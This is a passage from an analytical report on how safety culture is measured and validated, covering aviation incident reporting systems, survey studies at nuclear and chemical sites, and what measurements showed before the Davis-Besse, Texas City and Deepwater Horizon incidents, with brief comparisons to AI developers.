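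The committee was less interested in the survey numbers than in what the FAA did with them. Quoting an earlier Academies report, it called survey metrics "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". It considered surveys useful mainly for starting conversations between managers and staff.

### What the FAA's reviewers concluded about methods

Before the 2023 survey, FAA researchers had reviewed 184 publications on safety culture from aviation and other industries. *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation* (Key, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that surveys are the easiest way to compare groups and track change, but they collect only people's own accounts. Interviews provide more detail but take longer and reach fewer people. Observers can see how staff actually work, but they need to understand both the job and human behaviour, and their presence may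 disturb the work. Accident reviews rest on factual evidence, but not every accident reflects a poor culture.

The reviewers recommend combining methods in a cycle. A focus group helps to choose the questions for a survey, and the team compares the answers with incident reports, audits and observations. More focus groups then explore the results before the organization acts on them and repeats the cycle. The reviewers found that only 32% of researchers had tested the predictive validity of their instrument.

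### How a report reaches NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

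The FAA responded by creating a national reporting programme, and it asked NASA to run it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976 and now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Anyone can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what happens to it:

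1. Two analysts with aviation experience read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, without naming the reporter.
2. They select some reports for fuller analysis, and may telephone the reporter to clarify the details.
3. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved. It sends the reporter the strip of the form that carries their name, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
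4. Analysts add the fully analysed reports to a public database and destroy the originals.
5. Lessons go back to the industry through alerts, research studies and a monthly newsletter that prints extracts from reports.

NASA can pass on concerns about hazards but has no power to correct them. In 2023 it relayed one about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway.

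### What protection the reporter gets

NASA holds pilots' reports because a pilot would have good reason not to confess to the FAA, which grants licences and punishes violations. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the agency will not ask NASA for anything that could identify a reporter, and states that nobody has breached confidentiality under NASA's management. NASA also bars its analysts from having ongoing jobs with the FAA or the airlines. Pilots don't have to rely entirely on the FAA keeping its promise, because NASA soon no longer has the reporter's name.

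The FAA may still learn about a violation some other way, for example from an air traffic controller. In that case it can make a formal finding against the pilot, but it waives the fine or licence suspension under four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
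- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

Many airlines also run their own reporting programmes, under rules set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). A committee with one member each from management, the employees' union and the FAA reviews each report and tries to agree on whether to accept it and how to respond. If the members cannot agree on a report of an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept it. The committee may ask the reporter to take more training, or recommend that the airline change a procedure. The airline can refuse, but the programme's manager has to record the reason.

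The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, as long as the employee completes any required training. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, and the FAA may use their full contents as evidence. The committee also rejects reports of reckless or intentional violations, but the FAA has to investigate those independently.

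The airline programmes can follow up a report more thoroughly than NASA can, because the committee can interview the reporter and check later that the fix worked. But employees have to trust a committee that includes their employer and their regulator.

### Just culture and its blind spot

Both systems depend on just culture, the rule that staff can report honest mistakes without punishment but still face sanctions for reckless acts. If an airline punished every error, people would hide their mistakes, but a complete amnesty would prevent it from disciplining a pilot who flew drunk. Everyone also needs to know in advance which acts can be punished. Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite warn in *Accidents* that if an airline mishandles reports, its pilots lose the motivation to file them.

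Voluntary reporting is better at revealing slips and unexpected hazards than drift into routines that a whole group has accepted. Suppose the mechanics at one base have for years skipped an inspection step that they consider pointless. They know the manual requires it, so the violation is intentional, and a mechanic who reported it could lose the programme's protection. New recruits may not know the step exists. In Vaughan's account of Challenger, the engineers stayed silent because they had followed NASA's procedures and had no violation to report.

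### What to count

The FAA's guidance states that airlines can use information from these programmes to measure safety culture. Four measures are practical for an organization that keeps good records.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per unit of activity | Divide the number of reports by flights or hours flown | A rise may mean more events or greater openness |
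| Spread across teams | Count the teams that filed at least one report | Some teams meet fewer hazards than others |
| Share of events known only from a report | Divide the events with no other record by all reported events | Better automatic monitoring lowers the share even if staff are just as open |
| Time to closure | Take the median number of days from a report to the completed response | Managers can shorten it by closing reports too early |

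The third measure adapts the FAA's category of "sole-source" reports, which describe events the FAA has no other evidence of. The committee cannot reject such a report for being late. Suppose an airline receives reports on 60 events in each of two years, and that 45 of the events in the first year would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but only 20 in the second. Staff are reporting as many events as before, but now mostly ones that managers could have found out about anyway. Unless the airline has improved its monitoring, this change is a reason to ask whether staff have become more guarded.

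Differences in report counts between teams also need context. In February 2026 NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. There may be fewer mechanics, and their mistakes may be harder to notice, so the gap doesn't show that they are less willing to report. But if one maintenance base files no reports for a year while similar bases file dozens, the difference should be investigated.

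### Why the number of reports is ambiguous

Suppose an airline has 200 dangerous events in one year and its pilots report 30% of them. The safety department receives 60 reports. The next year there are 400 events and the pilots report 15%, so the department again receives 60. The number of events has doubled, but the number of reports has not changed. Dividing by the number of flights doesn't reveal the increase either, because with 100,000 flights in each year, the rate is six reports per 10,000 flights both times.

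The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the reporting fraction, which is the share of events that staff report. Neither the number of events nor the reporting fraction can be worked out from the number of reports alone. Drift could easily raise the number of events while lowering the reporting fraction, because people who get used to a hazard may let it happen more often and also stop thinking it worth reporting.

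Organizations interpret changes in the number of reports they receive differently. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) treats a fall in reports from US Air Force transport crews, from 688 in fiscal 2024 to a projected 543 in 2025, as a cause for concern. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* interprets a decline among charter operators as encouraging, but says the foundation will watch for "reporting fatigue". Its earlier *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) was more cautious about a fall from 210 reports in January to 146 in June, listing seasonal effects, better safety and lower participation as possible reasons. Reader lists an 80% increase in incident reporting at one large air traffic organization among the benefits of the EUROCONTROL programme.

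A change in the number of reports may have more than one explanation. Key and colleagues expect reports to surge after a good programme starts, because staff are willing to speak up, and perhaps to fall later as the organization fixes the problems. The FAA advises against using NASA's reports to determine trends, though it considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

Attributing a rise in reported errors to better reporting can also conceal a real decline in safety. Between fiscal 2009 and 2010, recorded errors by US air traffic controllers rose by more than 50%. The FAA attributed most of the rise to new reporting programmes. Government auditors checked this explanation in *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) using data from the centres that control high-altitude traffic, where automatic equipment had detected such errors for years. Errors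 there had risen by 39%, from 353 to 489, so at least part of the overall increase was real. An AI developer that collected near-miss reports would need a similar automatic record to interpret them.

### Counting events with flight recorders

Airlines can use flight-data monitoring to count events independently of pilots' reports. A recorder on the aircraft stores measurements throughout the flight, and software flags an event whenever a measurement crosses a set limit, such as a maximum speed. The airline can then check whether the pilots reported that event.

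Nichanian and colleagues examined 123,140 flights by a major European airline between June 2019 and May 2021. Flight recorders picked up 3,702 events that were possible precursors of the accidents listed below, and pilots filed reports on 398 of these events (10.8%).

| Type of accident the event could lead to | Recorded events | Events with a pilot report | Reporting fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
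| Leaving the runway | 2,327 | 101 | 4.3% |
| Loss of control in flight | 895 | 149 | 16.6% |
| Flying into the ground | 307 | 55 | 17.9% |
| Mid-air collision | 173 | 93 | 53.8% |

There were 13 times as many runway events as mid-air events, but the two types were reported in about equal numbers. Runway events also had the highest average severity. The reporting gap is partly because collision-avoidance alerts, which made up about half of the mid-air events before the pandemic, must be reported. Nichanian and colleagues also cite research showing that pilots are more willing to report problems with weather, equipment or procedures than their own errors.

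Pilots can report a low fraction of events without hiding anything. Most of these reports were optional, and pilots may reasonably have considered many of the events too minor to mention. But they reported only about 20% of the events in the most severe group, so the airline would have missed many serious events without its recorders.

The same data show that the number of reports can fall even as people report a larger share of events. Before the pandemic, there were 76 reports for 576 recorded events that could lead to loss of control, or 13%. In the pandemic's later stage, there were 21 reports for 58 recorded events, or 36%.

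The estimated fraction of events that are reported becomes more precise as the number of events grows. If recorders detect 200 events and 60 have a matching report, the fraction is 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. With 20 events and six matching reports, the fraction is still 30%, but the margin is about 20 points. A small airline would have to combine several years of data to detect even a halving of the fraction.

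Recorders also miss everything that nobody has set a limit for. A badly written procedure or an exhausted mechanic may leave no trace in the flight data. NASA tried to count events by surveying pilots, but a National Academies committee found that many answers were implausibly high and that suspiciously many ended in zero or five, which suggests that pilots had rounded them. An airline also can't safely assume that staff report unrecorded problems at the same rate as recorded ones, since the fraction of recorded events that staff reported at the European airline ranged from 4% to 54% depending on the type of event.

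## Do safety culture scores predict safety performance?

Researchers have seldom been able to check safety culture questionnaires the way an airline can check its pilots' reports against its flight recorders. Most have compared the answers with injuries or with other answers from the same people. The main exception is the American nuclear study by Morrow and colleagues, who compared staff's answers with records that the NRC and INPO had collected for other reasons.

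### The American nuclear study

In the summer of 2010, about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 US nuclear sites, 97% of those operating, were invited to take an online survey. Of the 6,333 invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. One of the two missing sites had asked not to take part because it was busy with another survey, and the other was left out by mistake.

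Staff rated their agreement with 110 statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers sorted the statements into nine factors, groups of statements whose ratings tend to rise and fall together, and kept the 60 statements that worked best. The factors were management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility, questioning attitude, communication, personal responsibility, the priority of safety, and training quality.

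Colleagues at the same site often gave different answers. The researchers' test for differences between sites implies that only about 6% of the variation in individual answers was between sites. Averaging 46 people's answers evens out much of the disagreement and gives the overall site score a reliability of about 0.73. This is good enough for a study of 63 sites, but any single site's score still contains a good deal of error.

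Statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", predicted safety performance least well. The average answer was 6.54 out of 7, and because nearly everyone agrees with them, they can hardly distinguish a good site from a bad one.

### Eleven outcomes over two years

The researchers compared the scores with 11 outcomes, first for 2010 and then for 2011. A negative correlation means sites with higher scores tended to have fewer problems. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant correlation. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 63 sites, the cutoff for significance is about 0.25 in either direction.

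| Outcome | Where the figure comes from | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | Plant records | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations to the NRC | Complaints, mostly from staff | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| All findings with a cross-cutting aspect | Inspectors' judgement | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings labelled human performance | Inspectors' judgement | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings labelled problem identification and resolution | Inspectors' judgement | −0.37* | −0.27* |
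| Open cross-cutting issues | NRC's judgement | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Category of NRC oversight | Findings and plant records | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | Measurements | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | Plant records | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | Plant records | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Worker injury rate | Plant records | 0.01 | −0.25 |

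The overall score was significantly correlated with six of the 11 outcomes in the same year (2010) and seven in the next (2011). Its average correlation was almost the same in both years, at −0.26 and −0.27, although Morrow and colleagues concluded that same-year correlations tended to be stronger.

The outcomes differ in how independent they are of the survey. Shutdowns, lost power and chemistry are the most convincing, because staff opinions of managers don't determine whether a reactor shuts down. Allegations are less convincing, since unhappy workers could both give low scores and complain to the NRC. Findings depend on which label an inspector chose. The outcomes also overlap, so the table contains fewer than 11 separate tests. Findings labelled human performance are part of the total in the row above, and enough findings with the same label could lead to a cross-cutting issue.

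The injury rate was the only outcome with no significant correlation with the overall score in either year. Morrow and colleagues suggested that injuries are less relevant to safety culture than the other outcomes, which would support using such a survey to predict failures of the technology. The evidence for their suggestion is weak. The 2011 correlation for injuries, −0.25, is right at the cutoff for significance and almost the same as the one for shutdowns, −0.27. Two of the nine factors, questioning attitude and decision-making, were significantly correlated with injuries in 2011.

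### How much could be chance?

If there were no real relationships, one would expect about one of the 22 correlations to be significant by chance. The researchers found 13 significant correlations, and 21 of the 22 were negative, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be luck.

The individual results are much less certain. A strict correction for 22 comparisons raises the cutoff for significance from 0.25 to about 0.38. Only the correlations with all labelled findings in 2010 and with chemistry in 2011 pass it. This correction is too strict when outcomes overlap, but the ordinary margin of error is also wide. For shutdowns in 2011, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to −0.49, or from almost no relationship to a fairly strong one. Even if the true correlation is −0.27, another study of 63 sites would find a significant result only about 57% of the time.

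Results for single factors are even less reliable. In 2010, training quality had the strongest correlation with shutdowns of any factor (−0.46), but in 2011 the correlation was −0.09. A manager who saw only the 2010 results might have spent heavily on training to prevent shutdowns.

The researchers also ran regressions to find the combination of the nine factors that best fits each outcome. Some of the fits were strong, with the factors together explaining 52% of the variation in allegations in 2010 and 48% in 2011. But with 63 sites, even nine random predictors would explain an average of 9/62, or about 14.5%, of the variation.

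Most of the 11 regressions for 2011 are close to this figure, and four explained less than 14.5% of the variance. Only the regressions for allegations and chemistry were significant. After the standard adjustment for the number of predictors, the share of variance explained was 39% for allegations, 15% for chemistry and 6% for shutdowns.

The 2010 result for allegations also depends heavily on one site, where workers made 66 allegations that year, compared with an average of six per site. The mean and standard deviation in the paper imply that this site supplied about four-fifths of the variation in allegations, so the regression mostly reflects how staff there answered the survey. The highest count in 2011 was 16, so that year's result depends much less on a single site.

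Nine scores predict little better than one partly because they are largely the same score. The correlation between management commitment and the overall score is 0.98. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry about Safety Culture* (Miller, Hammond and colleagues, 2019) found a similar overlap with a different questionnaire. In 21,059 responses from American nuclear organizations, a single factor, covering managers' decisions, behaviour and systems, accounted for 75% of the variation that the questions had in common. Staff seem to answer most safety culture questions according to what they think of management.

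### Does a poor score come before poor performance?

Morrow and colleagues surveyed each site once, between June and August 2010, so only the 2011 outcomes all came after the survey. But sites with problems one year often have them the next. To show that the survey gives early warning, the researchers would have had to test whether it predicts next year's problems better than this year's problems do, and they did not. If the correlation between a site's shutdowns in 2010 and in 2011 was 0.5, then among sites with the same 2010 record, the correlation between survey score and 2011 shutdowns would be only about −0.11. With the same assumption for chemistry, it would still be about −0.38. A manager who already had last year's shutdown count might learn little more about shutdowns from the survey, but could learn something about chemistry.

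A third factor could also influence both the scores and the outcomes. For example, a plant with a generous budget may have better equipment, fewer shutdowns and more contented staff. Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show what causes what, and they recommend repeating the survey over several years. They worked for the NRC and INPO. INPO owns the survey data, so outsiders would need its cooperation to check the results.

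### What a correlation of −0.27 is worth

Suppose the NRC had decided in 2010 to watch the quarter of sites with the worst survey scores, about 16 of the 63. If scores and shutdowns both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of −0.27 gives each of these sites about a 37% chance of being in the worst quarter for shutdowns the next year, compared with 25% by chance. The NRC would have watched about six of the 16 sites with the most shutdowns, compared with four if it had picked sites at random. It would have missed the other ten and watched ten sites unnecessarily.

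The strongest correlation with a later outcome, −0.45 for chemistry, raises the 37% to about 45%. A score like this could help decide where to look first, but it is much too weak a predictor to declare a site safe or unsafe.

The survey may predict shutdowns better than these figures suggest, because shutdowns are partly a matter of luck, which no survey can predict. When events happen at random around a steady rate, the variance of their count is about equal to the average count. In 2010 the average was 1.05 shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of reactor operation, and the variance between sites was 1.61. After allowing for sites with more than one reactor, about half of that variance was probably luck. If the same was true in 2011, the correlation between a site's survey score and its underlying shutdown rate would be about −0.38. This estimate still has a wide margin of error.

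The 11 outcomes also don't include major accidents. A shutdown is much less serious than a meltdown, and 63 sites over two years are far too few to test whether the scores predict major accidents.

### The same test at chemical plants

Chemical companies also try to prevent releases and explosions, and they call this process safety. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) studied 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer. They compared 7,728 employees' answers to 12 statements with the company's records of environmental releases, fires or explosions, and property damage. The records covered the year before and the year after the survey, with incidents classed at four levels of severity.

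This gives 144 correlations, each between one survey answer and later incidents of one type. Five were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly seven expected by chance. When the answers were instead correlated with incidents from the year before the survey, ten of 144 were significant.

All five involved one of two statements, that the site did a good job of routine housekeeping and that people promptly corrected safety problems. Sites where staff were more positive about housekeeping had fewer minor fires and explosions the next year (−0.44) and fewer of the more serious environmental releases (−0.42). These correlations are as strong as any in the nuclear study, and housekeeping was also related to earlier incidents of all three types, so chance isn't the most likely explanation.

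Two other statements sound more like safety culture. One was that operators had the power to shut down equipment when a safety device failed, and the other was that managers focused on process safety in audits and inspections. Neither was related to any kind of incident. The sites' average answers varied more on these two statements than on housekeeping, which counts against Payne and colleagues' suggestion that the company was so well run that its sites hardly differed on such matters. Perhaps staff are better at reporting what they can see, such as a leaking valve that nobody has fixed, than at judging managers' priorities. If so, concrete questions would make a better survey than general ones.

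The company's most severe incidents, such as those causing more than $150,000 of damage, were too rare to analyse.

### The evidence on injuries

There are many more studies of injuries, and three meta-analyses have each combined the results of many of them into one estimate. The earliest is Sharon Clarke's *The relationship between safety climate and safety performance* (2006). The other two are *Workplace Safety* (2009), by Christian, Bradley and colleagues, and *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), by Beus, Payne and colleagues. The correlations below are between climate scores and accidents or injuries, corrected for unreliable measurement.

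| Meta-analysis | What researchers measured first | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Accidents | 25 | −0.22 |
| Clarke | Climate | 6 | −0.33 or −0.35 |
| Christian and colleagues | Either | 6 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries | 10 | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Climate | 11 | −0.24 |

Clarke's second figure is −0.33 according to Beus and colleagues and −0.35 according to Morrow and colleagues.

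All these averages are in the same range as the nuclear results. The meta-analyses disagree about whether climate is more strongly related to later accidents or to earlier ones. Clarke found a stronger relationship with later accidents. Beus and colleagues, who could compare the two only for the average scores of whole groups (the figures in the table), found the opposite and concluded that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries. Their two figures are too close together, and the studies too few, to support that conclusion. But both meta-analyses show that people's answers reflect accidents that have already happened, so a low score may be partly a result of past accidents.

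The correlation also varies widely between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between safety climate and later injuries lies between −0.65 and 0.18 in 95% of settings. A survey could therefore predict injuries well in some workplaces and be useless or slightly misleading in others. Only one part of the surveys, perceived management commitment to safety, was consistently related to later injuries, with an average correlation of −0.30 and a range from −0.41 to −0.18. The overall correlation between climate and later injuries was also weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period, so scores seem to go out of date.

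Some surveys correlate more strongly with injuries because they include questions that don't measure safety climate. Beus and colleagues found that questions about how dangerous the job is inflate the correlation between survey scores and past injuries. Roofers are more likely than clerks to call their work risky and to have been hurt, however good their managers are.

Later papers often cite these findings without such qualifications. For example, *How it safety climate formed* (He, 2019) calls safety climate "a robust predictor of safety outcomes". The average correlation is negative in every meta-analysis, but its size varies too much from place to place for anyone to assume that the correlation will hold in a new industry.

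### Studies that followed workplaces over time

Morrow and colleagues also review three studies that measured climate first and outcomes later, with mixed results. Neal and Griffin (2006) followed work groups for five years. Groups with a better climate became more motivated to work safely, motivation affected behaviour, and safer behaviour was followed by fewer accidents the next year. But climate did not directly predict the next year's accidents. Neal and Griffin suggest that climate is too many steps away from an accident. If each step is only a moderate correlation, the product of several will be small. For example, three correlations of 0.5 multiply to 0.125.

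Climate scores predicted safety performance better in Zohar (2000), which covered a shorter period. In one manufacturing company, groups with worse scores had more minor injuries requiring medical attention during the following five months. These injuries were common enough to count, but they are very different from a failure of the whole plant.

Mearns and colleagues (2003) compared offshore oil and gas installations. Those with better scores tended to have fewer accidents, more clearly in the first year than in the second, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. With only 13 installations, a correlation had to be about 0.55 to reach significance. If the true correlation were 0.27, a study of that size would detect it about one time in seven. Comparisons of AI developers would have the same problem, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

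### A contractor at Hanford

A more recent nuclear study reports many significant relationships between safety culture and performance, but it provides little evidence that culture scores predict performance. *Interpretive Guide to "Understanding the relationship between safety culture and safety performance indicators"* (King and Hammond, 2023) explains and reprints the study. The study covers the contractor that looks after 177 underground tanks of radioactive and chemical waste at the US Department of Energy's Hanford site. Staff completed a survey in 2017 and again in 2020, with response rates of 57% and 66%. The researchers compared four culture factors with 29 of the company's performance indicators, including injuries, contamination events and missed medical appointments.

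The researchers concluded that safety culture was significantly related to performance. However, only 6% of the correlations with monthly indicators and 2% of those with quarterly indicators were significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

The regressions gave more striking results, but some of them used four predictors to explain seven quarters of data. Four predictors made of random numbers would explain about 67% of the variation on average. One regression explained practically all of it, but with so few quarters, that is very weak evidence about safety culture. The researchers also do not explain how they paired a survey taken once with up to 29 months of indicators.

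Some results were the opposite of what would be expected. In 2020, better scores for leadership and communication went with more unexpected events, such as burst pipes and failed valves. The researchers suggest that visits from senior managers may distract workers, or that trust in managers may make them complacent. Both explanations are possible, but chance alone would probably produce a few contrary results among so many comparisons.

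This was not a test of prediction, because almost all the indicators for 2020, and most of those for 2017, date from before the survey ended. Nearly all the indicators were also the company's own measures, and the lead researcher worked for the organization that designed the survey.

### Britain's validation study

Siegl, Clarke and colleagues, who developed Britain's nuclear safety culture survey, NISCI, tested it in 2023 on 3,480 staff at 15 of the country's 17 nuclear organizations. *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)* reports that the survey's six dimensions together explained 48% of the variation in how staff rated their organization's safety performance and 17% of the variation in how they rated their own.

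The 48% figure is not comparable with the American nuclear results, because the same people supplied both the culture scores and the performance ratings behind it. An employee who is pleased with the company tends to rate both highly, even if neither rating is accurate.

Siegl and colleagues also asked 67 ONR inspectors to rate the organizations they inspected on 11 indicators. Organizations with high ratings scored significantly higher on all six dimensions than those with low ratings. When the researchers divided the organizations into three groups instead of two, the top group scored higher than the middle one only on senior leadership, accountability and reporting.

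This is better evidence, because inspectors see an organization from outside and their ratings don't depend on the mood of its staff. But the sample is only 15 organizations, regardless of how many people filled in the survey. Inspectors may also base their ratings partly on how openly managers talk about safety, which the survey measures too.

The researchers left out accident and performance records because accidents are rare, companies record them differently, and a company with an open reporting culture may look worse because it reports more. These are good reasons, but as a result nobody has shown that NISCI scores are related to any independent record of safety. Shaw (2023), in *Development of a safety culture model and measure*, writes that the tool "predicts safety performance" as rated by workers and inspectors. "Predicts" here means that the scores help to estimate those ratings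 statistically. The researchers did not check which organizations later performed badly.

### Is there a replication?

Nobody appears to have repeated the American nuclear study since 2014 using independent records for most of an industry. Recent research has mostly returned to injuries. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024) used Korean workers' answers from a single point in time. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of Ethiopian building workers, also used answers from a single point in time and relied on workers' own accounts of their injuries. Its researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a poor climate led to injuries or injuries lowered workers' opinion of the climate. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* (Geczik,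 Lee and colleagues, 2024) used two waves of surveys from American fire departments, but both were convenience samples, made up of the departments that were easiest to recruit.

Researchers could attempt a replication in Britain, because Shaw describes plans to collect a much larger set of NISCI responses from 2024 onwards. They could compare each organization's score with its shutdowns, leaks and enforcement notices in later years. With 17 organizations, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.48 to be statistically significant. To detect one of 0.27, they would need to compare individual sites and combine several years of records.

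## What did the instruments show before major accidents?

Major accidents are so rare that we can learn little about them from statistical studies. The main evidence comes from investigations of individual disasters, which can establish what an organization had measured beforehand, who saw the results and what they did about them. Measurement can fail because the instruments miss the problem, because people see the problem in the results but do nothing effective about it, or because managers rely on worker injury rates, which can improve while the risk of a major accident grows. More than one of these failures can occur at the same site.

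### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking cooling water had eaten away nearly six inches of metal in the head of the reactor vessel, leaving only about a quarter of an inch. Lochbaum (2017) argues in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* that if that layer had given way, the accident could have been worse than Three Mile Island. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, and the report is mainly a criticism of the NRC.

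According to Lochbaum, the NRC had considered Davis-Besse the safest plant in its region, and perhaps in the country, and had moved its inspection effort to other plants. That left the NRC fewer chances to find evidence that it was wrong. Lochbaum mentions no safety culture survey from before the discovery, and the NRC only later began to look for cultural weaknesses during inspections. So this was a failure of ordinary regulatory oversight, and it doesn't show how a questionnaire would have performed.

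People inside the plant had that evidence. Managers had repeatedly obstructed attempts to clean and inspect the reactor head because of the cost and the pressure to restart quickly. According to an NRC comparison quoted by Lochbaum, staff raised problems, but managers left the problems uncorrected for long periods. At the Millstone plant, which shut down in 1996, staff had kept quiet because they feared retaliation.

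A survey that covered only whether staff felt free to speak up might have given Davis-Besse a good score. A question about whether managers fix what staff report would have been more likely to expose the problem, as would a list of overdue repairs.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled during start-up. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people. A survey had finished about two months earlier, so this case offers the most detailed record of what an organization knew about its own safety culture before an accident.

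Don Parus, the manager of BP's Texas City refinery, commissioned the survey after a fatal accident in September 2004, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*. He wanted to know the "brutal facts". Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, including 69 supervisors, in late 2004 and delivered their report in January 2005, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

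Staff believed that the refinery rewarded production and staying within budget above everything else, and they blamed accidents mainly on production pressure, lack of time and understaffing. The consultants reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. Senior contractors pointed out hazards that they said other plants in the area would not have.

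These workers were afraid of the danger and said so when asked, unlike the NASA engineers in Vaughan's account of Challenger, who had come to regard theirs as normal. The contractors could also compare Texas City with other plants, which made it easier to see how unusual its hazards were. The case is good evidence that a survey with interviews can reveal a danger that staff already recognize, but much weaker evidence that it can reveal one they have stopped noticing.

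Parus and the refinery's other leaders accepted the findings. In February 2005 they presented them to two BP vice presidents, along with the refinery's three deaths in 2004 and the poor condition of its equipment. BP's refining executives had ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005, and Parus had managed to reverse less than half of it. The refinery's managers asked the executives to restore another $41 million in the 2006 budget. On 15 March, eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

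The manager who had commissioned the survey believed its warning but did not control the budget. The executives who did were paying attention to the refinery's injury rate, which was a third of the industry average. A BP vice president told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. Even Parus, summarizing the survey for supervisors six days before the explosion, wrote that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

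BP's own records of major-accident safety showed the opposite trend. Escapes of oil, gas or chemicals from the equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process safety tasks that the refinery completed fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. The process safety manager said this rate had fallen since 2003, when the refinery stopped using it to calculate bonuses. In 2004 the refinery ranked 79th out of 82 US refineries for the share of time its equipment was available to run.

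According to the Telos consultants, the refinery focused on injuries because an injury counted against the manager in charge at the time, whereas the consequences of neglected maintenance might not appear until someone else had the job. The refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997, so a manager could realistically expect to leave before those consequences appeared.

BP's executives could not have repaired years of neglect in two months, even if they had acted on the survey at once. They could have shut down dangerous units, but they would have needed to know which ones. The survey described conditions across the whole refinery, and the refinery's own hazard studies had never identified that the tower could overfill. A good culture survey can show that a site needs urgent attention, but engineers still have to find the specific hazard.

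### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig lost control of an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). BP had leased the rig from the drilling company Transocean. Transocean had recently hired Lloyd's Register, a British inspection firm, to study its safety culture.

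Two inspectors visited the rig from 12 to 16 March and spoke to at least 40 workers in interviews and focus groups, according to the law firm Parker Waichman LLP's summary of a New York Times article. The survey was confidential, and its results became public because journalists obtained copies.

Survey results from the Deepwater Horizon rig were mixed. Only 46.3% of participants felt they could report a risky mistake of their own without reprisal (Chernoff, *Study*, CNN, 2010). The group was small, and 19 out of 41 workers would produce that percentage. But almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the matter was within the rig's immediate control, according to a passage quoted in Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010). Lloyd's Register considered the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management.

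These answers could be consistent with each other. A worker may readily report a leaking valve but be afraid to admit dropping a tool, and the fear participants described was specifically about dropped objects.

Workers also complained that equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over planned maintenance. *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (Urbina, 2010) describes a separate equipment assessment that supported this complaint. It found that nobody had fully inspected important parts of the blowout preventer, a stack of valves for sealing the well in an emergency, since 2000, although guidelines called for an inspection every three to five years. Of all the results, this one had the clearest connection to a blowout, and it came from checking equipment and records.

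Transocean had also received a warning from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which had inspected four of its North Sea rigs in 2009. The inspectors described a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance" (Time, 2010). They also found strengths, including training and good communication about incidents, according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*.

The Lloyd's Register visit ended only five weeks before the blowout, which left very little time to write up the survey, circulate it and change how the rig worked. It is unclear whether anyone with the power to act had read the results by then. Transocean had more time to respond to the British warning, which it received about two months before the blowout, and much more time to notice the overdue inspections.

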